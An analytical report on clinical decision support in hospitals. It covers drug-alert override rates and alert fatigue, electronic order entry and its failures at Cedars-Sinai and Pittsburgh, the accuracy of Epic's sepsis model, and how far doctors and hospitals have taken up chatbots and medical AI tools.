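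That holds only if the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, and the study cannot establish this because the clinicians it compared also differed in other ways. Low acceptance may also partly cause the extra reminders. If a clinician overrides a vaccine reminder, the patient still lacks the vaccine, so the reminder may well appear again at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then get more reminders and more repeats. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits the theory badly. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this result.

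The finding about workload needs similar caution. Visits per year show how much a clinician worked, not how rushed each visit was. A clinician who works two frantic days a week would count as having a light workload. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so it cannot rule out that a tired doctor at the end of a crowded clinic dismisses more alerts than a rested one.

Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians become desensitized to reminders by following six new ones for at least six months each. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65. That decline was probably due more to the season than to desensitization, because more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the winter. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly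 for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. The reminders were new, but years of earlier ones could already have dulled clinicians' response to anything that appeared in the same kind of window. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with a different result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Overload currently has somewhat better support than desensitization, and repeated alerts are the most plausible cause, but the evidence comes mainly from reminders rather than from the drug alerts that clinicians override most.

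### How would anyone know that clinicians have alert fatigue?

Researchers define alert fatigue differently. PSNet defines it as clinicians becoming desensitized to alerts, a mechanism for which Ancker and colleagues found no evidence. Van der Sijs defines it as a mental state that results when alerts take up too much time and energy, and that can lead clinicians to override relevant alerts without justification. By her definition, a doctor who quickly dismisses a hundred false alerts but stops to consider the real one does not have alert fatigue.

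"Alert fatigue" is a common term in the literature, but there is little agreement on how to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews that reported on alerts and found only one with explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which measures clinicians' exposure to alerts but not the effect on them. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Some of the original studies may well have used better criteria that the reviews left out.

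The lack of a definition matters because different causes need different remedies. Ray and colleagues point out that fatigued clinicians should override all types of alert at similar rates, since they have stopped distinguishing between them. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably still distinguishing between alerts, though perhaps badly. A hospital would then do better to explain the danger more clearly than to cut alerts, because it could end up removing useful ones.

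In the outpatient data from Isaac and colleagues, clinicians seem to have distinguished between alerts. They accepted from 2.2% to 43.1% of the interaction alerts that the software graded as high-severity, depending on the kinds of drug involved. The grade itself had much less influence, since they accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts and about 7% of the rest. They apparently relied more on what they knew about the drugs than on the grade.

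However, clinicians' knowledge can be wrong. Van der Sijs and her colleagues asked 18 junior doctors to enter orders for invented patients and interviewed them about the alerts that appeared. The doctors handled 30% of the alerts incorrectly, including those where they did the right thing for the wrong reason. Most of these errors came from applying a mistaken rule. Some doctors, for example, thought they could safely override an alert because they would monitor the patient's blood, but named the wrong substance to measure. Only about a quarter of the doctors showed signs of alert fatigue, such as clicking an alert away without noticing it. Fewer alerts might have helped those doctors, but would not have corrected the others' misunderstandings about drugs.

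Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences. This measure is a clear improvement on counting alerts or overrides, but judging which responses were appropriate is expensive, and nobody has yet tested whether the measure works. It also assumes that fatigue takes time to develop. If a hospital switches on thousands of alerts at once and overwhelms its doctors in the first week, there may be no good baseline to compare against.

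### Two doctors with the same override rate

A high override rate does not by itself show fatigue or harm. In the example of 1,000 orders, a perfect doctor who reads all 108 alerts will accept the 9 real ones and override the other 99, for an override rate of 92%. A second doctor who reads none of the alerts and accepts 9 at random will have the same override rate, but on average will catch fewer than one of the nine dangers.

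Targets for override rates have the same weakness. The 2006 review mentions a proposal that clinicians should override no more than 40% of alerts that strongly recommend a specific action, and notes that its proponents did not explain the figure. If a hospital applied the target to the check in the example, its doctors would have to accept about 65 of the 108 alerts. At least 56 of those would be false, so the doctors would be changing dozens of good prescriptions to meet the target.

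Doctors may also override an alert and still act on it. In Rotterdam, more than a third of the interaction alerts that doctors overrode recommended measuring something in the patient's blood, such as potassium. A doctor who followed this advice would override the alert, give the drug and order the test, and the software would record only the override. Weingart, Simchowitz and colleagues (2009), in *Clinicians’ Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, report that 63% of the clinicians they surveyed had responded to an alert in the previous month by doing something other than stopping or changing the prescription. The true share may be lower, because people tend to remember being more diligent than they were. But Van der Sijs found that the Rotterdam doctors rarely ordered a heart tracing after an alert that called for one, partly because they could not order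 it from the same screen.

Overrides can be harmful even when most of them are appropriate. In a 2018 study of intensive care patients, Wong and colleagues judged about four in five overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with a potential or definite injury from a drug. The researchers could identify these only by reading the patients' records.

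## Why did hospitals keep alerts that clinicians overrode?

Doctors have to read the alerts while prescribing, but hospital managers choose the software and decide which alerts stay on. The managers bought the software for computerized order entry, and the alerts came with it.

Clinicians dislike alerts less than their override rates suggest. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that they generally favour having interaction alerts. A doctor can want protection against a rare mistake and still find most of the warnings useless. Doctors might well have said yes if a manager had asked them whether to have alerts at all.

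### What hospitals thought they were buying

Much of the pressure to install order entry came from people who would never use it. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that avoidable errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. A California law required hospitals to have formal plans to eliminate or substantially reduce medication errors by January 2005, according to a news report reproduced in DocNotes' *Cedars Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003). Large employers formed the Leapfrog Group, which wanted 75% of a hospital's doctors to order electronically. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* reported that fewer than 1% of private hospitals fully met the group's standards.

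Managers also had evidence that order entry worked. In 1998 Bates and colleagues reported that serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55% after Brigham and Women's Hospital introduced order entry. Preventable injuries from drugs fell by only 17%, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005) reports that medication errors fell by 17% to 81% across early studies, but that most of these studies counted potential errors rather than actual ones.

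PSNet attributes the fall in prescribing errors to standard doses and the end of illegible handwriting as well as to decision support, so alerts account for only part of it. A hospital would keep the first two benefits even if its doctors overrode every alert, and those benefits could be good reason to keep the system.

Alerts also produced memorable successes. *The Digital Hospital* (2005), a magazine cover story, describes how the chairman of internal medicine at a New Jersey hospital ordered an HIV drug and received a warning that it could interact dangerously with an antidepressant. A manager is more likely to remember a case like that than the seconds other doctors lose to false alerts.

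### The revolt at Cedars-Sinai

Doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles forced their managers to withdraw an order-entry system that the hospital had built for $34 million and introduced in the autumn of 2002. NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, a Washington Post report from March 2005, gives the fullest account. Only a fraction of the roughly 2,000 doctors who could treat patients there had helped to develop the system. One lung specialist said that admitting a patient used to take three minutes of scribbling and now took 30 to 40 minutes. Another doctor timed his colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that such complaints were exaggerated.

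The alerts drew the most complaints. An infectious-disease specialist ordered 1 gram of the antibiotic vancomycin, because pharmacies dispense it in multiples of 250 milligrams. The computer rejected the order because it had calculated a dose of 928 milligrams. In January 2003 several hundred doctors confronted management, and the hospital suspended the system after three months of use.

The hospital's own data suggested that the alerts had some effect. Doctors withdrew 35% of the orders that triggered an alert, a much larger share than in most studies of drug alerts. The medical director of information services took this as a sign that the computer was preventing dangerous reactions. But the 35% may include sensible orders that doctors cancelled and retyped in a form the computer would accept, so it does not show how many of the orders were dangerous.

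These doctors probably had unusual leverage. Many ran private practices and could perhaps have taken patients elsewhere, and everyone still knew how to order on paper. Even so, they got rid of the alerts only by getting rid of order entry altogether. The removal was also temporary, as KPCC's *Can fine-tuned alerts help you spend less time in the hospital?* later reported that Cedars-Sinai was using electronic alerts.

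### Errors in Philadelphia and deaths in Pittsburgh

Two studies in 2005 found dangers in order entry that had little to do with overridden alerts. For *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel and his colleagues observed and interviewed staff at a large teaching hospital and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors easier to make.

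In one of these, the screen listed the units the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook them for recommended doses. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10-milligram tablets, a doctor who seldom prescribed it might order 10 milligrams when the patient needed 30. Between 73% and 82% of the junior doctors had used the display this way during the previous three months. More than half had trouble identifying which patient they were ordering for.

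Critics replied that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital studied no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). The survey also measured doctors' reports of risky situations, not injuries to patients. These are fair limits on the study's numbers, but a newer system could still have a confusing screen. The hospital's order-entry system did not give interaction warnings, which appeared only on the pharmacy's computer, so better alerts would not have fixed most of the problems Koppel found.

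Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial system in October 2002, hoping to become one of the first US children's hospitals where doctors entered every order by computer, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006). It switched over in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared children transferred from other hospitals during the 13 months before the change and the 5 months after it. Of the 548 children in the later group, 36 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier death rate. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high in the later group, with a plausible range of 1.94 to 5.55.

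In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), a trade article, Carcillo described how the system delayed treatment. An order that took seconds on paper could need 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on one order, the doctor could not enter another, even if the child was getting worse. Nurses could no longer take urgent drugs from the ward cabinet before the order was in the computer.

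A hospital in Seattle installed the same system and got a different result. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, studied its children's intensive care unit for 13 months before and after the installation.

| Hospital and patients | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
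| Seattle, all children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle, transferred children in intensive care | 9.6% | 6.29% |

The decreases in mortality in Seattle were not statistically significant, and only 284 of the patients there were transfers. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, considered the two studies almost impossible to compare because their designs and installations differed so much. One weakness of the Pittsburgh comparison was that the five months after the change ran through a winter, when children have more serious infections.

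Still, the delays that Carcillo described could plausibly have caused harm, and Seattle had prepared for them. Its leaders met Pittsburgh's before installing the system. Del Beccaro and colleagues report that, as a result, the hospital created standard sets of orders to save time and kept a way to obtain emergency drugs without the computer. A third children's hospital, at Stanford, also learned from earlier installations, and its adjusted death rate fell by 20% after it introduced order entry in 2007.

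Carcillo doubted that administrators would give up an expensive system unless an agency made them. Pittsburgh did not need to give up its system. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*, staff there found the cause of the rise in deaths and reversed it. To managers elsewhere, this would have been a reason to install order entry more carefully rather than do without it.

### Payments, standard software and fear of lawsuits

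Only 17% of US hospitals had computerized drug ordering in 2008, so most had no drug alerts to override. The next year Congress passed a law that paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic records. By 2015, 75% of hospitals had at least a basic record system, according to *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020).

To qualify for the payments, individual professionals had to declare that they had kept drug-interaction and allergy checks switched on for the entire reporting period, according to *Drug Interaction Checks* (2014) from CMS, the US agency that runs the programme. Hospitals had a similar condition in the programme's first stage. The declaration required only a yes or no, and nobody had to report whether clinicians heeded the checks. CMS's rules for the second stage, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic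 Health Record Incentive Program—Stage 2*, set out cuts in Medicare payments for those who did not meet the programme's requirements.

ONC's *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024) requires certified order-entry systems to show these warnings automatically before an order is complete. The systems must also let hospitals adjust the severity of interaction warnings, but only certain users may do so. Ordinary prescribers therefore could not expect to reduce the severity themselves.

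These rules explain why nearly every US hospital came to have alerts, but not why each had so many. A hospital could meet the rules with far fewer warnings than its drug database supplied. Override rates were also high in Boston and Rotterdam before the payments began.

Alerts were also easy to leave alone because they are part of the record system. Order-entry systems now come with drug-safety software, as Sutton and colleagues note, so a hospital gets thousands of warnings without choosing any of them. Each one stays by default unless a pharmacist or committee takes the time to remove it.

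The other reason is fear of lawsuits, which can affect hospitals as well as the companies that supply the alerts. If a clinician overrides a correct alert, the hospital can show that its system gave a warning, but if the hospital had switched that alert off, it would have to defend a decision made by identifiable people. PSNet's evidence for this fear is a commentary, not a count of lawsuits, so the fear may well exceed the risk. A cautious manager might still see little to gain from switching off alerts to find out.

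The US rules may soon matter less. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, partly because many of the required functions are now well established in the products. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the general criterion for clinical decision support among the 34. Hospitals would probably keep most of the alerts anyway, since they are already built into the software.

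### What the alerts achieved

Early reviews gave managers reason for optimism. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, which covered trials up to January 2010, found that 9 of 11 systems using alerts or reminders improved the process of care, meaning what clinicians did. Its companion review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, was less favourable. The process of care improved in 52% of the trials that measured it, and patient outcomes improved in 31% of the trials that measured them, mostly on indirect measures such as laboratory values.

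Kwan and her colleagues pooled the sizes of the effects in 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients, because counting successful trials does not show how much care improved. A trial that raises vaccination by 3 percentage points counts the same as one that raises it by 30. The trials covered many kinds of on-screen decision support, not only drug alerts.

| Measure | Improvement, in percentage points |
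|---|---|
| Patients who received the recommended care | 5.8 |
| Prescribing | 4.4 |
| Vaccination | 5.9 |
| Test ordering | 6.8 |
| Patients who reached a clinical goal, such as controlled blood pressure (median of 30 trials) | 0.3 |

In a typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so the software would have raised this to about 45%, still leaving more than half without it. Results varied widely, and the best quarter of trials reported gains of 10 to 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation, so a hospital could not use their results to predict whether its own alerts would do as well.

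The effect on patients' health is much smaller partly because only some of the patients who receive a treatment benefit from it. Suppose the recommended treatment controls blood pressure in 20 more of every 100 patients who receive it. If the software gets that treatment to 5.8 more patients in 100, only about 1.2 more in 100 will have controlled blood pressure. A simple trial with about 1,100 patients in each group would have a good chance of detecting the change in treatment, but detecting the change in blood pressure would require roughly 29,000 in each group.

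Small trials can therefore miss a real benefit. The median gain of 0.3 points does not prove that decision support fails to help patients, but it gives a hospital little reason to assume that decision support helps. Half of the trials that reported clinical goals had results between a loss of 0.7 points and a gain of 1.9. In an editorial on the analysis, Sarkar and Samal (2020) called these systems' performance disappointing and partly blamed the difficulty of building good decision support inside commercial record systems.

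### Attempts at repair

Hospitals unwilling to remove alerts could still rank them. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two teaching hospitals, only one of which displayed drug interaction alerts differently by severity. Clinicians there accepted 29% of the alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, but only because the software blocked the order. The result for less severe alerts is better evidence that ranking helped, although the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

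Blocking an order can do harm. In a randomised trial that Strom and colleagues reported in 2010, an alert made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors gave up the combination after 57% of these alerts, versus 14% in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

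Ranking alerts by severity also depends on reserving the top grade for real dangers. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, clinicians overrode most of the "very severe" alerts, but doctors accepted 79.2% of the changes that pharmacists recommended after reviewing the overrides. The pharmacists had read the case and seldom recommended a change, so their advice was much more selective than the software's alerts.

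Removing alerts takes steady work. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts that appeared about 488,000 times a week. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians and other staff had reviewed 84 of them over two three-month rounds, and that weekly appearances fell by about 15%. A national programme in the Veterans Affairs health system cut the messages in a primary care doctor's electronic inbox from an average of 128 a day to 116. Doctors would hardly notice 12 fewer messages a day, and neither figure shows that clinicians paid more attention to the alerts and messages that remained.

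Careful screening can lead clinicians to accept a larger share of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that primary care clinicians linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts after the hospitals had tried to remove unimportant ones. The researchers then sampled overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. Nearly a third of the sampled overrides were mistakes, so these clinicians still dismissed some alerts they should have followed, even after the screening.

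### Machine learning and the Epic sepsis model

Drug alerts follow fixed rules. A model that learns from past patients could in principle raise fewer false alarms. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released such a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its warnings came after a doctor had suspected an infection.

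Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust with data from their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

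| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

Of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 would develop sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with about 163 patients without sepsis. False alarms outnumber real ones for the same reason they do with drug alerts.

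The new version was better than the old one, whose positive predictive value was 7% to 14% in the same four systems. With the new version, staff would have to check four to eight flagged patients, depending on the system, to find one with sepsis. That may be worthwhile for an illness that kills quickly, especially since the model's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted on a suspicion of sepsis. The study did not test whether the warnings saved lives.

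The number of alerts depends on how often the model calculates risk as well as on its accuracy. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. If every high score set off an alert, only one in every 21 to 35 alerts would be followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours after an alert would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

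By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first, although several outside teams had already found that it performed poorly.

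## How far have hospitals taken up general-purpose chatbots, and for which tasks?

Clinicians have often started using chatbots on their own, whereas hospitals installed alerts that clinicians then had to work with. By late 2026 most US doctors used some form of AI at work, and many had started before their hospitals offered them any. Hospitals were also buying chatbots and connecting them to patients' records. Where a chatbot can read the record, clinicians use it mainly to find information and write documents. They also ask AI about diagnosis and treatment, but many use search tools built for medicine for this rather than general-purpose chatbots.

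### What the adoption figures count

Surveys often fail to distinguish between a hospital buying a chatbot licence, its clinicians using the chatbot regularly, and their using it to decide on a diagnosis or treatment. A hospital can pay for thousands of accounts that few people open, and a doctor can use a chatbot every day only to draft letters to insurers.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a large organisation of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. It listed 17 uses of AI and asked which, if any, they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, according to the full report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally. The published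 total of 81% also includes the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered, and the AMA labels it "any awareness or use".

The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians chose, up from 13% in 2024. Another 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to summarise patients' charts. Only 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12%. That figure probably understates AI's influence on decisions, because a doctor who asks what the guidelines recommend for a patient with failing kidneys might count that as summarising research. However, several of the 17 uses, such as translation, do not require a chatbot.

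Other surveys have higher figures partly because they count different things. Doximity (2026), an online network for doctors, counts physicians who would like to use AI along with those who already do. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* describes a survey in seven countries. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, from Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools to hospitals, is about how often clinicians use AI. A national survey cited in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* covered hospitals instead of individual doctors.

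| Source | Who the figure describes | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doximity | 3,151 US physicians | 94% | Using AI or interested in using it |
| EMARKETER | 1,165 physicians in seven countries | 92% | Using generative AI in clinical practice |
| AMA | 1,342 US physicians | 72% | Using AI for at least one of 17 purposes |
| Wolters Kluwer | Doctors | 52% | Using generative AI daily |
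| *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* | US acute care hospitals, except federal ones | 31.5% | Generative AI connected to the record system |
| AMA | 1,342 US physicians | 17% | Using AI for help with diagnosis |

Another 24.7% of the hospitals planned to connect generative AI to their records within a year, though this could be software that drafts replies to patients' messages rather than a chatbot. Pennic (2026) reports in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93% of health systems deploy AI of some kind, but fewer than half have a dedicated environment for testing it. The survey covered "more than two dozen" leaders, according to UPMC (2026), the Pittsburgh health system whose research centre helped to produce the report. With so few respondents, each answer can change the result by about four percentage points.

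### A hospital-wide assistant in Brussels

Surveys depend on what doctors remember and are willing to report, so usage logs are better evidence. The most informative published record of use comes from Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that the hospital built into its Epic record system.

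A doctor opens the assistant from a patient's record, in a window that looks much like ChatGPT. The software gives the language model the patient's age, sex, allergies, long-term conditions and drugs, and up to 20 documents from the record. The doctor types a question, perhaps about the result of an earlier scan, and the answer comes with a list of the documents the model used. As with MYCIN, the doctor has to ask for advice, but doesn't have to retype the laboratory results. The model is Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It runs on a $400,000 server that the hospital also uses for other projects, and no patient data leaves the hospital's network.

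In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Griot and colleagues report that 18 of them (64%) used it daily, while 5 gave up after trying it. "Daily" seems overstated, because the active physicians averaged 2.32 conversations a day, and at that rate 18 people would reach 482 conversations in about 12 days.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations.

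| Purpose of the conversation | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis (pilot) or clinical decision support (hospital-wide) | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The share of conversations about clinical decisions fell by more than half after the pilot, to 11%. The drop may reflect a change in users rather than less interest among doctors. The pilot users were all senior physicians who had volunteered, whereas the later users included nurses and students, who make fewer diagnoses. The later share still amounts to 1,643 conversations, or about ten a day. In one pilot conversation, a physician asked what could explain a fall in a patient's blood oxygen. Among other causes, the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not thought of.

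Many people used the assistant, but on average each held only 14 or 15 conversations in just over five months. Most conversations must have been a single question, because users sent only 20,225 messages in total. Griot and colleagues count 561 people (54.6%) as active because they used the assistant at least once a week after first trying it. Someone who first tried it in the final week would have met that standard easily.

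The record has other weaknesses as evidence of adoption. Griot and colleagues do not report how many people had access, so 1,028 users could be most of the hospital's clinical staff or a small part of it. They used the same language model to sort the conversations by purpose, giving it only the first message and an automatically generated title. If a doctor asked for a summary and then asked about treatment, the conversation would therefore count under summaries. The study also did not measure time saved or the effect on patients. Still, the number of conversations per day rose gradually during the period, and it would more likely have fallen if the tool had interested people only as a novelty.

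*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) provides a larger dataset, from Scout, a tool that uses a language model to search and summarise patients' records across a health system. 2,635 people used Scout 80,465 times, or about 31 times each. Attending physicians, residents and fellows accounted for two-thirds of the uses. Nurses who had access used it more often than attending physicians, averaging 36 tasks each compared with 28. But the health system did not include nurses when it opened Scout to staff generally in July 2026. The nurses who used it had gained access through trials and limited launches, so they were probably unusually keen.

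Scout's costs help explain why hospitals may hesitate to open such tools to everyone. In the 29 days after the system-wide launch, the median physician task cost $0.26 but the mean was $1.10, so a minority of demanding requests must have cost far more than the rest. Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud warned that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity could stop health systems from expanding their pilots (Hughes 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*). Google sells cloud services to hospitals and is not a neutral source, but Scout's figures show that costs can be hard to predict.

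### ChatGPT for Healthcare and its rivals

Most hospitals will buy a chatbot rather than build one. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, in January 2026. In April it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which individuals can use for documentation and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*.

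ChatGPT for Healthcare had no direct link to Epic's records until OpenAI added one on 1 September (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or which recent laboratory results to review before an appointment. ChatGPT gathers the relevant parts of the record, summarises them and cites the entries it used. Some hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside Epic, so that clinicians can use it without leaving the chart.

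After a hospital buys the product, its ChatGPT administrator and its Epic team have to set up the connection and approve the users, and each user signs in with an Epic account, according to OpenAI's instructions. Clinicians with individual accounts cannot use the connection.

OpenAI names seven organisations as launch partners: UCSF, HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai, AdventHealth, Boston Children's Hospital, Baylor Scott & White Health and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Two of them have a history with clinical software. Doctors at Cedars-Sinai forced the hospital to withdraw its order-entry system in 2003, and specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson for Oncology. Large hospitals are evidently willing to buy a general-purpose chatbot, but OpenAI does not say how many of their clinicians use it. In September, UCSF Health's chief executive said his organisation, a pilot partner,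 was still "exploring" the Epic connection.

OpenAI's own tests suggest how it expects hospitals to use the connection. It had physicians rate ChatGPT's responses in 27 uses, including preparing for a visit, building a timeline of an illness, reviewing a patient's drugs and summarising a case for the next shift. They rated 99.1% of the responses safe, though that does not show whether such help improves decisions. The uses OpenAI names mostly involve reading and condensing a record, which is also what the staff in Brussels did most.

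Other companies compete for the same work. Microsoft offers Dragon Copilot inside several record systems, including Epic. Google sells its Gemini models to health systems through its cloud business, and Anthropic has a version of Claude for healthcare organisations. The strongest competitor may be Epic itself, because hospitals already have its software. According to Sacra's investment research page *EHR Vendors Control Clinical AI*, Epic introduced a tool in February 2026 that listens to visits, drafts notes and prepares orders, and its record summaries are used more than 16 million times a month. A hospital that gets summaries from Epic has less reason to pay for a chatbot that also produces them.

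Some new chatbots cover only medicine and are designed to help with clinical decisions. In November 2026 Mayo Clinic Platform launched one that draws on Mayo's medical knowledge to help with diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties, according to TechTarget's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*. UpToDate, a reference work doctors have long used, now also has a chatbot interface.

### Doctors who started without their hospitals

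The most widely used of these medical tools in the United States seems to be OpenEvidence, a free service that answers questions using medical journals and shows advertisements, many from drug companies. It does much of what people expected ChatGPT to do for doctors, though it is not a general-purpose chatbot. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) relays the company's claim that about 650,000 US physicians use it, and that they consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. That is about 40 encounters per physician. In about 60% of searches, a physician describes a patient and asks what to do.

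These are a fast-growing company's figures about its own product, and outside evidence suggests a lower number. *Have a thorny medical question?*, a June 2026 New York Times article republished in the Miami Herald, cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. But the survey was older and use was growing quickly, so the company's figure could also be right.

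Executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned from OpenEvidence at a meeting in 2025 that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors already used the company's app regularly. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician and the system's chief clinical innovation officer, had seen this on a night shift that summer. A patient arrived with puzzling symptoms, and within seconds two medical students and a resident were consulting the app. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced that it would add a link to OpenEvidence in the patient record.

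*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, 2026) found even wider use at a large teaching hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. In August and September 2025, 54 of its 70 hospitalists, the clinicians who look after patients on the wards, answered an anonymous survey, and 36 of them (67%) used AI in their clinical work. Of these, 28 chose OpenEvidence as their platform and only 4 chose ChatGPT, but respondents could choose only one, so some of the 28 may also have used ChatGPT. EMARKETER's survey found that 83% of physicians used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with 4 out of 54 unless many doctors use several tools.

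The hospitalists' answers also seem to contradict the logs from Brussels. Of the 36 who used AI, 31 had used it to list possible diagnoses and 31 to choose tests or treatments, but only 11% of the Brussels conversations concerned clinical decisions. This is partly because Bagla counted people, while Griot and colleagues counted conversations. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis once a month counts as a user in the survey but adds very few conversations to a log. Most of the hospitalists said they used AI for each task no more than a quarter of the time.

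The difference probably also depends on whether each tool has access to the patient record. Clinicians can ask an assistant connected to the record to find last year's scan, and they do. A tool without access cannot do that, so a doctor who opens it is more likely to have a question about medicine. If this is right, the share of decision questions in a hospital's logs is a poor measure of how often its doctors consult AI on decisions, because they may ask those questions elsewhere.

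Bagla's hospitalists used AI without their hospital's endorsement, but that doesn't mean they broke its rules. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 healthcare professionals about AI tools their organisations had not authorised, often called "shadow AI". Forty percent had come across such a tool at work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% had used one (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators). One in ten respondents had used one in direct patient care.

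The survey does not separate personal ChatGPT accounts from other unauthorised tools. People may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, so the true share is probably higher. Half the respondents gave faster work as a reason for unauthorised use. About 27% of healthcare providers cited better functions or the lack of an approved alternative, and more than 25% mentioned curiosity, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Supplying a good chatbot may therefore reduce unauthorised use, but it would not remove every reason for it. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate and benefits if hospitals worry about free competitors.

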